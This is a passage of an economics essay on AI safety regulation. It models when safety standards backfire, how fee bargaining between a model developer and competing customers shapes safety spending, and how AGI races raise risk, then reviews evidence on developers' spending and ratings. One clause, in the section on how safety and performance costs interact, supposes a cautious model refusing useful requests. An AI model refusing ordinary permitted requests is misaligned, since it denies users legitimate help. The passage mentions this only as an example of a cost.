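| Downstream 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Downstream 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
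| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer 0.5, downstream 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Imposing a demanding standard on only the downstream company doubles safety, from 0.5 to 1. The developer supplies 0.29 of this because the downstream company would drop out if it supplied any less. The downstream company supplies the other 0.71 and has a payoff of zero. Because costs rise with the square of effort, this uneven division gives a combined payoff of 0.41, compared with 0.5 if the two companies split the effort evenly. If the standard were above 2, no level of developer effort would let both companies cover their costs, and the product would disappear.

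A standard for the developer alone reverses the division, because the downstream company still adds its usual 0.25 and collects half of the additional revenue from the safer model. Such a standard never backfires, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, but in this example it can't reach the joint optimum either. The developer would abandon the model if it had to raise safety beyond about 0.68, so final safety can't exceed about 0.93.

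In the last row, the companies reach the joint optimum. The developer can add 0.5 because it knows the downstream company must add the rest, and the downstream company doesn't have to make up for a careless developer. Laufer and colleagues call this kind of regulation a *commitment device* because it makes the companies keep a promise that both would like to make. The companies would even be willing to pay for it.

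Setting two standards doesn't by itself prevent regulation from backfiring. Suppose the regulator required 0.1 from the developer and 0.45 from the downstream company. The developer would cut its effort from 0.25 to 0.1 and earn 0.215, and the finished product's safety would fall to 0.45. In this example, the regulator can rule out backfiring only by setting the developer's standard to at least 0.25, the level the developer would have chosen without regulation.

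The paper suggests that the commitment device may help explain why AI companies sometimes call for regulation. That is possible, but in the table the developer also has a less admirable reason, since it earns 0.25 when both companies face a standard and 0.41 when only the downstream company does. A developer that followed the model would therefore welcome regulation and argue that it should apply to the uses of AI.

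### How general the result is

The first version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, from March 2025, proves that backfiring doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. In the simple game, whatever the size of the costs and revenue, there is always a standard slightly below the unregulated level that makes the product less safe, provided that costs are quadratic and each company receives some share of the revenue. As in the example, the developer loses almost no revenue by letting the downstream company comply with such a standard, and it saves a substantial part of its costs.

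The range of standards that backfire depends on how the revenue is split. In the example, standards backfire only between 0.45 and 0.5 when the developer receives 20 percent of the revenue, but from about 0.30 when it receives 80 percent. A developer with a large share was doing most of the safety work, so it can cut back more.

The March version also proves that standards can help both companies under the same conditions. The regulator requires each company to do slightly more than it would have chosen, by an amount ε (epsilon), which raises final safety by 2ε. Each company had stopped where further effort would cost as much as it earned, so a small increase barely reduces its profit, while the other company's increase brings it revenue at no cost. In the example, each company gains 0.5ε − ε². The gain is largest when ε is 0.25, which gives the standards of 0.5 and 1 in the table, and falls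 to zero when ε reaches 0.5.

Laufer and colleagues show that a safety standard can backfire even when the companies negotiate the revenue split. In their example, the downstream company faces a standard of 0.49, and the two companies choose the split after seeing it. Their combined payoff is highest when the developer gets 87.75 percent of the revenue. The developer then brings safety to 0.245, and the downstream company raises it to 0.49 and earns nothing. The standard therefore lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49, a drop of only 2 percent.

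Bargaining helps more with the standard of 0.4. If the companies gave the developer slightly less than 40 percent, doing nothing would no longer be its best choice, and the product would stay at 0.5. Their combined payoff would be about 0.37, compared with 0.24 under an even split. By the same calculation, standards below about 0.44 no longer backfire. This assumes that the companies choose the split with the highest combined payoff. The developer might resist, because it would earn 0.16 instead of 0.2. Still, backfiring is a smaller danger when companies can renegotiate after a rule appears than when an old contract binds them.

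The June 2025 version lets each company invest in both safety and performance, either of which can bring in revenue. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 games, one for each combination of 507 pairs of standards and 98 ways of splitting the revenue. They compared three rules for choosing the split: the highest combined payoff, the highest product of the two payoffs, and the best result for whichever company does worse. Under every rule, some standards backfired and others made both companies better off. The best pair of standards for the companies together was again 0.5 and 1.

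All of the games use the same costs and the same revenue per unit of safety or performance, so they represent one market under many rules. Their number is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and they don't show how often real standards would backfire.

When the game includes performance, the downstream company has profits from performance to protect, so it will accept more safety work before it walks away. With an even split, the developer can leave all the safety work to it for any standard up to 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the simpler game. The more valuable a product is for reasons unrelated to safety, the more of the cost of safety the developer can pass on.

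The June version also allows safety and performance to affect each other's costs. If a company improves performance by p and safety by s, its cost is a·p² + b·s² + 2k·p·s. A positive k means that the two interfere, as when a cautious model refuses useful requests, and a negative k means that work on one makes the other cheaper. With r_p and r_s as the revenue from a unit of performance and of safety, Laufer and colleagues prove that some standard backfires whenever, for both companies,

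k < the smallest of √(a·b), a·r_s/r_p and b·r_p/r_s

Under this condition, both companies invest in safety and performance even without regulation. If all the other quantities are 1, the condition is simply that k is below 1. Some pair of standards is guaranteed to help both companies only if k is also not too far below zero. When safety work makes performance much cheaper, companies may already profit from doing both, and forcing them to do more safety work may not raise their profits.

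### What the result depends on

The 2026 PNAS version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* describes its numerical examples as illustrations, not calibrated measurements of current regulation. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer says the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. The result's practical relevance therefore depends on how well the model's assumptions fit real companies.

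The most important assumption is that a safer product earns more, since this is the only reason either company invests in safety without regulation. A standard can backfire only if the developer was already investing voluntarily and can cut back. The assumption seems reasonable for invented blood tests, because clinics would pay more for an assistant that made fewer mistakes, at least if they could tell. It is much less reasonable for harm to people who never buy the product. If customers pay nothing extra to protect those people, companies won't invest in protecting them without regulation, so a standard can't reduce that investment. Laufer and colleagues note that a standard cannot backfire when companies would otherwise invest only in performance. The warning about backfiring therefore applies mainly to ordinary product quality, where the case for regulation is usually weaker than it is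 for harm to outsiders.

Even when safety raises revenue, one standard may cover very different markets. The March version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* illustrates this with one developer that supplies three industries, where every downstream company faces the same standard of 1.2. Safety falls in two of the industries, and so does the total across all three. Adding a standard of 0.8 for the developer prevents these declines and still improves the least safe product. To avoid backfiring with a single downstream standard, a regulator would have to set it above the safest industry's existing level of safety, which might drive the other industries out of the market.

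In the model, the downstream company also has no other developer to turn to. In the example, it accepts a payoff of 0.04 because the alternative is zero. If it could earn 0.12 by building on a rival developer's model, the first developer would have to do enough of the safety work to keep it from switching. Under the standard of 0.4, that would cost the developer more than it saved, so the developer would stay at 0.25. Standards nearer to 0.5 would still backfire. Competition between developers therefore narrows the range of harmful standards but doesn't eliminate it, and the effort of switching between models limits how much competition can help.

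The form of the contract also matters. In this game, the companies agree on a percentage of revenue before either invests, and the developer receives that percentage however little safety it supplies. In practice, software companies often pay by the amount of text processed, and a developer whose model is visibly unsafe may have to charge less. Backfiring does not occur in Tsoy's model, where the companies bargain over fees after the developer has invested.

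Penalties in the model are strict enough that no company sells a product that breaks the standard. In the example, though, the standard can backfire even when enforcement is weak. Suppose the downstream company expects to lose F, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, if it sells a product below 0.4. If F is small, the company may ignore the rule, but the developer can make compliance just worthwhile by doing a little of the work itself. The developer still gains by cutting back as long as F is more than about 0.0015, which is less than 1 percent of what the downstream company would earn without regulation.

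The beneficial pair of standards needs far stricter enforcement. With the developer at 0.5, the downstream company gains 0.0625 by stopping at 0.75 instead of 1, so F must be at least that large. This minimum is a third of the company's unregulated payoff and more than 40 times the penalty at which the weak standard starts to backfire. A regulator with little money for inspections might therefore cause the harmful effect but be unable to achieve the helpful one.

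Enforcement also requires someone to measure safety. The game treats safety as a single number that the regulator can observe and the downstream company can only raise. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a model can erode the safety its developer built in, especially when anyone can download the model. The downstream company may then undo some of the developer's work, and the result that a standard for the developer alone can't backfire may no longer hold.

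Neither company's payoff includes harm to anyone else, so the joint optimum of 1 is best for the two companies but not necessarily for patients. Suppose each unit of safety also spares patients harm worth 0.5. The best level for everyone together is then 1.5, with each company contributing 0.75. Each would receive 0.75, spend 0.5625 and keep 0.1875, the same as it earned without regulation. The companies would support standards that brought safety to 1, but each further step towards 1.5 would reduce their profits. If each unit of safety spared outsiders harm worth more than 0.5, the best standards would leave both companies worse off than no regulation, and the regulator could no longer expect either of them to ask for regulation.

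## One model developer and many competing customers: a game of fees

In the shared-revenue game, a weak standard backfires because the developer collects the same percentage however little safety it supplies. In Tsoy's model, the developer has to negotiate its fee with several competing downstream companies after it has done its safety work. The developer still spends less on safety than would be best for the companies jointly, but the shortfall often wastes money without making the products less safe, and weak standards don't backfire.

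### The moves and the cost of accidents

Tsoy gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots may offer bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The same structure fits a developer whose customers are 20 software companies, all using its model to build rival note-taking assistants that they sell to clinics.

As described earlier, the developer does its safety work first, then the fees are set, then the customers do their own safety work, and then sales take place. Accidents cost the customers money, through fines or a damaged reputation, but cost the developer nothing directly.

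A customer's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the number of examples the customer collects, and n is the developer's number plus one, which represents the model's safety before any additional training. The exponent ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, discounts the developer's examples because they are less relevant. The sum k + n^ρ is the effective total. The constant b is the accident cost per unit when the effective total is 1, and β (beta) determines how quickly accidents become rarer as the total grows. If β is 1, doubling the total halves this cost. The constant a covers ordinary production and the accidents that no amount of training can prevent.

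The formula has the same mathematical form as one from computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb asked how much a company should spend to protect information, given its vulnerability and the loss a breach would cause. The company should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that for two broad classes of functions relating spending to the probability of a breach, the best amount never exceeds about 37 percent of the loss the company would expect without protection, though it can be higher for other functions. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the company protects itself without help. Tsoy adds a supplier whose work also reduces the loss, and uses the state of competition to work out how much the loss matters to each customer.

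### Why customers top up to a fixed total

Suppose each example costs 1, β is 1, and accidents would cost a customer 400 in profit at an effective total of 1 example. At a total of 19 they would cost 21.05, and at 20 they would cost 20. The twentieth effective example saves 1.05, slightly more than its price. The twenty-first would save 0.95, so the customer stops at 20.

It stops there regardless of who supplied the earlier examples, so it adds 15 if the developer's work counts as 5. In general, the customer's target is

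(β · b · A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ (lambda) is the price of an example and A is the profit the customer loses for each unit increase in its cost per sale. A customer adds nothing if the developer has already reached the target.

In the shared-revenue game, the developer's effort always affected the finished product, but here it does so only once the developer passes the target on its own.

### What the developer earns from safety

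The developer's reward comes through the fee. Tsoy assumes that each customer and the developer split the gain from their deal, relative to the customer not using the model, and that each pair takes the other deals as given. The developer's share of the gain is φ (phi), its bargaining power. Suppose φ and ρ are both one half, and each customer pays a fixed subscription on top of the cost of running the model.

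If the developer goes from 16 examples to 25, it spends 9 more. Its effective contribution rises from 4 to 5, so each of the 20 customers saves 1. Each fee rises by half of that saving, so the developer earns 10 more and the step is worthwhile. The next step, from 25 to 36, also brings in 10 but costs 11, so the developer stops at 25.

That next step would have saved the customers 20 in total. If the developer received the whole saving, it would raise its spending to 100, because going from 81 to 100 costs 19 and going from 100 to 121 costs 21.

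| | Developer stops at 25 | Developer continues to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's spending | 24 | 99 |
| Each customer's spending | 15 | 10 |
| Spending by all 21 companies | 324 | 299 |
| Effective total in each product | 20 | 20 |

The developer underinvests by three quarters, and every assistant is as safe as it would have been otherwise. The companies simply spend 25 more than they need to, because 20 customers each collect examples that the developer could have collected once for all of them. While the customers are still topping up, the developer chooses

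n = (m · φ · ρ · λ / λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

where m is the number of customers and λₚ is the price of the developer's examples. The level best for the industry is the same expression with φ equal to 1.

If the developer continued to 100 at the usual fees, it would lose 25 and the customers together would gain 50, so they could compensate it and everyone would be better off. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and finds that the fee negotiations don't solve it. By the time a customer negotiates, the developer has already spent the money, and the customer has no reason to reimburse it. Economists call this *hold-up*. A customer could offer money in advance, but its 19 rivals would also receive the improvement it paid for.

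The kind of fee also affects how much the developer invests in safety. A fee for each piece of text processed raises the customer's cost per sale, so the customer sells less and loses business to its rivals. If the 20 assistants are moderately close substitutes, each dollar the developer collects through this fee costs the customer about $1.28 in profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, the developer then stops at about 15 examples instead of 25, and combined spending rises to 336. Subscriptions earn the developer more profit and lead it to invest more in safety, but companies that rent models often pay by the amount of text.

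### When the shortfall makes products less safe

The developer's underinvestment lowers safety only if the companies would jointly want it to go beyond the customers' target. This is more likely when a model has many customers. Suppose they all sell unrelated products, so adding another customer doesn't change anyone's target of 20. If prices and bargaining power are the same as before, then as long as customers are topping up, the best effective contribution for the companies together is half the number of customers, but the developer chooses only a quarter of the number of customers.

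With more than 40 customers, the companies jointly want a total above 20, but the developer doesn't pass 20 by itself until it has more than 80. With 60 customers, the total therefore stays at 20, when about 22.9 would be best. With 100, the developer does all the work and reaches 21.5, but the best level is 27.1, so the customers' avoidable accident costs are about 26 percent higher than at the best level.

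Products built on the popular model are still at least as safe as those built on the unpopular one, because every additional customer pays the developer something for its safety work. Only the popular model has a gap between the actual and the best level of safety.

### How competition among customers changes the target

So far we have assumed a target of 20 when working out the companies' joint interest. But when customers compete, that target may be too high to maximize the companies' joint profit, because of the business stealing described earlier.

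Tsoy measures how similar the products are with a number γ (gamma), from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. A reduction in a company's unit cost is worth more to that company than to the industry, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With 20 companies and γ at one half, this factor is about 7.3. Since β is 1 in the example, the target is higher than the industry would like by the square root of this factor, or about 2.7 times. If the 20 companies could agree to stop competing on safety, and to pay the developer accordingly, they would let the developer do all the safety work and accept an effective total of about 8. An agreement that solved the collective-action problem could therefore make the assistants much less safe.

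Market welfare, which includes the clinics' gains as buyers, is instead highest at a total of about 18.5, so customers who aim for 20 overshoot only slightly. The target is always below the market-welfare level when two customers compete, but with 20 customers it is above that level once γ exceeds about 0.3. Neither figure includes the harm to patients.

Competition can leave products less safe than they would be without it, even when spending on safety exceeds what the industry would like. This is because competition reduces each company's sales, and with fewer sales a company saves less from lower accident costs. In the example with 20 companies, the target is less than half what it would be if they sold unrelated products in markets of the same size. Tsoy finds that the target falls as products become more similar, then rises again when they are already close. With 20 companies, it starts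 to rise only when γ reaches about 0.95.

### Standards, audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy's formulas also predict what a regulator could achieve with different measures. The figures below apply them to the example of 20 customers and subscription fees, and assume the model remains worthwhile for everyone. Combined spending includes whatever the regulator pays.

| Measure | Developer's n | Each customer adds | Effective total | Combined spending |
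|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 15 | 20 | 324 |
| Standard of 30 for finished products | 25 | 25 | 30 | 524 |
| Audit that requires n = 100 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 299 |
| Fines that quadruple avoidable accident costs | 25 | 35 | 40 | 724 |
| Subsidy for half of customers' safety costs | 6 | 26 | 28 | 521 |
| Subsidy for half of developer's safety costs | 100 | 10 | 20 | 299 |

A standard below 20 has no effect, because the customers already reach 20. A standard above 20 raises safety and never makes the developer cut back, and it can make the developer do more. In the market with 100 unrelated customers, a standard of 24 would make the developer increase its examples from 464 to 576 and meet the standard alone. Its customers would otherwise have to make up the shortfall themselves, so they are willing to pay the developer for the extra work.

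Auditing the developer's model saves money in the example but leaves the assistants as safe as before. The effective total would rise above 20 only if the audit required more than 400 examples, and the companies would then spend more than they do without regulation. The developer might also leave the market.

Fines raise the customers' target but don't change what the developer does. Each effective example it supplies still saves a customer the price of one example, and fines don't affect that price. A subsidy for customers halves the price, so the developer's work saves them half as much, and the developer cuts its own examples by three quarters. Safety still rises because the customers more than make up the difference.

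The subsidy for the developer happens to produce exactly the level that the industry would choose while its customers aim for 20. It costs the regulator 49.5, and the companies together gain 74.5, so the regulator could recover the money by taxing them. Tsoy suggests this kind of financing as a way around the collective-action problem. But it doesn't help if the problem is that patients get too little protection. For that, the regulator would need one of the measures that raise the effective total, all of which cost more.

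### Rival developers, free models and liability

Customers who can turn to another developer negotiate lower fees. Tsoy argues that this doesn't change safety spending, because spending depends on how much the fee rises when the model becomes safer, and the alternative offer lowers the fee by the same amount however much the developer has spent on safety. This holds only if switching is costly for customers. Otherwise, developers will undercut one another until they can no longer cover their safety costs.

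The threat of a newcomer has a similar effect. A newcomer trying to win a single customer would have to recover its entire safety spending, 24 in the example, from that customer. The existing developer spreads the same cost over 20 customers. With half the bargaining power, it can charge each customer 12 for this advantage and earn 240 in all, or 216 after paying for the safety work.

This is probably the least convincing of Tsoy's extensions. Companies choose a developer before any safety work takes place, at random in the simplest version, so a developer can't attract customers by being safer or lose them by taking time over safety while a rival releases first. The model therefore doesn't include races between developers.

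Open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, also strengthen the customers' position without changing what the developer invests. But a customer that actually builds on one has to do all the additional safety work itself. In the example, each of the 20 customers would add 19 examples to reach the usual total of 20, for a combined 380 instead of 324. Safety would fall only in markets where the developer would have gone beyond the target, such as the one with 100 unrelated customers. Tsoy assumes that the free model has only basic safety, so customers would have less work to do if a company gave away a carefully trained one.

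In another appendix, the developer becomes liable for accidents in its customers' products, so it cares how much safety work they do and negotiates with them over that as well as the fee. If the regulator transfers part of the customers' existing liability to the developer, only the fee changes. It rises until the customers are paying for the developer's liability. If the regulator instead adds new liability that doubles the avoidable cost of accidents, the total rises from 20 to about 28. But if the new liability mostly covers accidents that training can't prevent, it makes the product less profitable, and Tsoy finds that safety investment could then fall.

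### Why one game backfires and the other doesn't

Tsoy attributes the backfiring in the shared-revenue game to its quadratic costs and its lack of a direct model of downstream competition or bargaining. The bargaining part of this explanation isn't quite right, because in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* some weak standards still backfire when the companies negotiate the revenue split before either invests. If bargaining explains the difference, the timing of the bargaining must matter.

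A small change to the shared-revenue example can test this. Costs are still quadratic and there is still one downstream company, but instead of sharing revenue, the two companies negotiate a fee after the developer has invested. The downstream company keeps all the revenue from additional safety, so it adds 0.5 to whatever safety level the developer chose. With equal bargaining power, the developer's best choice is 0.25, and final safety is 0.75.

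Suppose a regulator then requires 0.7 from the downstream company. If the developer does nothing, the downstream company has to spend 0.49 to earn 0.7, which leaves 0.21 to divide, and the developer gets 0.105. If the developer stays at 0.25, there is 0.5 to divide, and the developer keeps 0.1875 after its own costs. So it stays at 0.25, and the standard doesn't backfire. The same is true of every other standard below 0.75.

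This is because the two contracts reward different things. A share of revenue rewards the developer for the safety of the finished product, which the standard guarantees even if the developer does nothing. A fee negotiated afterwards rewards the developer for the work it saves its customer, and the standard can only increase that work. The test has one customer, so the result doesn't depend on competition. It doesn't depend on using non-quadratic costs either. The March version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* suggests that, with a revenue share, other polynomial costs would produce backfiring in almost the same way.

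The other candidate is the customers' response. Suppose the downstream company tops up to a fixed total, as Tsoy's customers do, but each party's stake is fixed in advance. A weak standard then usually has no effect, because the developer was already leaving the work to its customer and had no effort to withdraw. The exception is a developer with so much at stake that it does all the work itself. In the earlier example of total effort, a developer with a stake of 25 would supply 3.22 units even though it moves first, and the system would work 96 percent of the time. If a regulator required 2.5 units in the finished product, the deployer, with its stake of 5, would still find it worthwhile to supply them all, so the developer would supply none and reliability would drop to 92 percent.

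Fixed targets thus make backfiring rarer, but the timing of the fee rules it out. Either timing seems possible in practice. A developer that sets its price when it releases a finished model is close to Tsoy's case. One that has sold two years of access at a fixed rate and keeps updating the model during that time is closer to the shared-revenue game.

### Unequal customers and rare disasters

The customers in Tsoy's main model are all alike, so the model leaves out one way the developer's underinvestment can reduce safety. Suppose a small software company has so few sales that its target is 6 instead of 20. When the developer contributes an effective 5, the small company adds 1 and stops at 6. If the developer had continued to 100 examples, the company would have received an effective 10 without adding any itself. Its larger rivals reach 20 in both cases. In an appendix to Tsoy's paper that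 allows for unequal companies, the developer behaves in much the same way. But clinics that buy from the smallest companies get a less safe product because of the developer's shortfall.

The fixed target also depends on every example costing the same. This may be reasonable while errors are common, but once a product works well, its remaining failures are harder to find and each useful example probably costs more than the last. A customer facing rising costs would replace only part of what the developer left undone, so the finished product would be less safe. The exact shape of the accident curve matters less. Tsoy shows that customers still top up to a fixed total for any smooth curve where each further example prevents less harm than the last.

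To keep the mathematics manageable, the model also assumes that no customer saves enough from AI to drive a competitor out of business, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. The first assumption may not hold in industries that AI is changing quickly.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The accident curve comes from research on how a model's errors decline as its training data grows, and a company can learn where it is on such a curve only if errors happen often enough to count, as invented blood tests do. A customer has no record from which to estimate b for a disaster that has never happened. The customer also can't lose more than it is worth, so even a well-informed one would stop topping up long before the point that is best for the people at risk.

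## Evidence on model developers

In Tsoy's model, the developer spends too little on safety because its customers keep part of what that spending saves them. Checking this against a real company would require knowing what the developer spends on safety and what another dollar would save everyone who relies on its AI model. No developer appears to publish an audited series of its safety spending. The available evidence consists of partial disclosures, outside ratings, sales figures and what developers did in 2026 when safety became expensive.

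### What developers disclose about spending

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has disclosed more than most developers because it is preparing to sell shares to the public, but its draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the draft, Anthropic described the returns on safety investment as unclear and warned that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Anthropic said in a blog post that 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety in one sample week of July 2026. The share was 12 percent for research driven by AI systems.

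The 6 percent figure gives a rough upper limit in dollars. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), which covers the public prospectus of October 26. If all of that spending had gone to research, 6 percent would be about $540 million in six months, or 3.3 percent of revenue. The real figure for computing is lower if the sample week was typical, because some of the money paid for running Claude for customers. Salaries would add to the total.

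Devoting a small share of its resources to safety doesn't necessarily mean a developer is underinvesting. In the earlier example with 20 customers, nobody could tell from the developer's 25 training examples alone that it was underinvesting. The company also decides what counts as safety work. It could classify training that stops a model from inventing blood tests as either safety or ordinary product quality.

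Staff numbers are no more reliable. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications instead, using a language model to sort their titles into safety, capabilities and other work. It acknowledges that the count is hard to compare across companies, because Google DeepMind's output includes papers from an index while others' consists of posts on their websites. Safety papers may also reveal fewer commercial secrets than other research. If so, safety research's share of publications overstates its share of spending.

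### Safety ratings and published tests

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It rates what developers do rather than what they spend. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey. A score of 4 is an A and 2 is a C. The table compares the July 2026 scores with those in the December 2025 edition. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders before release.

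| Developer | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, Dec 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D | F |
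| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | not rated | F |

Seven of the eight developers graded in both editions scored lower in July. The top three developers' scores barely changed. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03. The average score of the other five fell from 1.08 to 0.84, although Meta improved. No developer scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable systems.

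These grades suggest underinvestment when judged against the benchmark that includes people outside the market, since the experts graded companies on what they thought responsible conduct required. The grades provide little evidence on whether customers would gain from more spending. Some indicators require almost no spending, such as answering the institute's survey or endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A developer that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly. A grade can also fall without any cut in testing if reviewers expect more as models become more capable.

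Like published findings about flaws, published test results are a public good, so theory predicts that developers will publish too few. Without these results, the software company that sells the note-taking assistant must repeat the developer's tests or trust that they went well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers rarely report how their most advanced models perform on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that their transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

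Testing also does little good unless the results can stop a release. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has no procedure linking dangerous test results to deployment decisions, and OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

### Do customers pay for safer models?

The clearest evidence would be a price difference between two equally capable models that differ in safety, or a survey asking buyers how much performance they had given up for safety. Overall sales are much cruder evidence because customers buy a model for many reasons.

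Anthropic has the highest safety rating, and its sales have grown very quickly. The number of customers that brought in at least $100,000 in a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 by September 2026, according to The Indian Express article on the public filing. Anthropic's reputation for safety evidently didn't prevent this growth and may have helped, but customers may have chosen Claude simply because it writes good code.

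Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter, which was slow by the company's standards, and the slowdown gives a hint about what customers respond to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to the practical quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's. He also mentions how Anthropic's model Fable retains customers' data. Privacy is a kind of safety, but the customer bears that risk itself.

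Limits that protect people other than the customer have had a different reception. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. The US administration then moved to restrict the company's other government business, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), and the courts have since given mixed rulings. In this case, a large buyer was unwilling to pay for the developer's safeguards and also penalised the developer for having them. One dispute with a military buyer can't settle what hospitals or banks want, but it fits the distinction between harm to customers and harm to outsiders.

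Safety problems can also delay sales. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. An order like this gives developers a financial reason to prevent misuse even if no customer would pay for it. But the pressure comes from the government, so it isn't evidence that the market rewards safety.

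Customers could at least react quickly. Many of Anthropic's large clients have no long-term contract, and two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. That makes the arrangement closer to Tsoy's game than to the shared-revenue game. A customer that supplies a tenth of a developer's revenue can ask for better safeguards and expect an answer, but it can just as easily leave for a more capable model.

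### Pressure from rival developers

Tsoy's model leaves out races between developers, which Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows development. The companies believe that being first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe harms all of them regardless of who causes it.

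An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how these assumptions work. Each developer has one unit of resources and spends a share x of it on speed. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's speed. If the winner spent 20 percent on speed, its AGI causes a disaster with a probability of 20 percent. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster costs every developer 1. With n identical developers, each one's best choice in equilibrium is

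x = (n − 1) / (3n − 1)

| Developers | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected payoff to each | Payoff to one that stops while the rest continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

Adding developers makes the race faster and more dangerous, which is also the full model's central result. With more than three developers, each expects a net loss from racing, but dropping out would be worse because the others would continue and might cause the disaster anyway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of developers at which the expected payoff turns negative the critical market size. That number is three here only because of the figures invented for this example.

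A promise to slow down can help the company that makes it. If one of two developers binds itself to cut its speed from 20 percent to 10, its rival no longer needs to go as fast and does best by slowing to about 15 percent. The chance of disaster then falls to 13 percent. The first developer's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22 and its rival's to 0.38, so both gain, but the rival gets most of the benefit without promising anything.

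With five developers, a developer no longer benefits from promising to halve its speed. The other four slow only from 28.6 to 27.5 percent, and the one that made the promise ends up with −0.16 instead of −0.14. It would gain slightly from a much smaller promise. All five would still be better off if they slowed down together. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may explain why developers support rules for the whole industry.

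The model supports several policies, depending on the market. Reducing the number of competitors slows the race, as does a cautious public project, which can lead private companies to take more care. Limiting resources such as computing power always delays AGI, but it makes AGI safer only above the critical market size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in a smaller market, companies with more resources reach AGI sooner and more safely. A regulator would therefore have to know whether the market is above the critical size, which nobody has measured.

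Consolidation would also leave downstream companies with fewer developers to choose from. A policy that makes the race between developers safer might therefore let the remaining developers pass more of the cost of safety on to their customers.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give a more exact condition for when expensive computing helps. A developer uses computing power X_p for performance and X_s for safety, with

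p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

where p is performance and s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster. A and B measure productivity, α and β determine how quickly more computing improves safety and performance, and θ (theta) determines how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. For two identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of computing improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

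Suppose α and β are both one half and a developer quadruples both budgets. Performance doubles. The extra safety computing alone would double the odds of safety, but the more capable system divides them by 2^θ. If θ is 1, the odds don't change. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 29 percent, even though the developer spends four times as much on safety. This is another reason not to judge underinvestment from spending alone.

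Rivalry can also make developers wait. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a company may hold back and learn from its rivals' experiments without paying for them. This free-riding among developers leads to too few entrants instead of a race. In the same paper, the advantage of being first can also lead companies to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar.

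Anthropic's filings suggest that the company sees itself in a race. The Indian Express reports that its draft prospectus described a continuous series of overlapping model releases as necessary to stay competitive. According to Mowshowitz, the company claims in the public version that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve AI that improves itself. Companies have reasons to impress investors with such claims, but the claims match the model's assumption about the value of being first.

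### Weakened pledges, pauses and a shelved release

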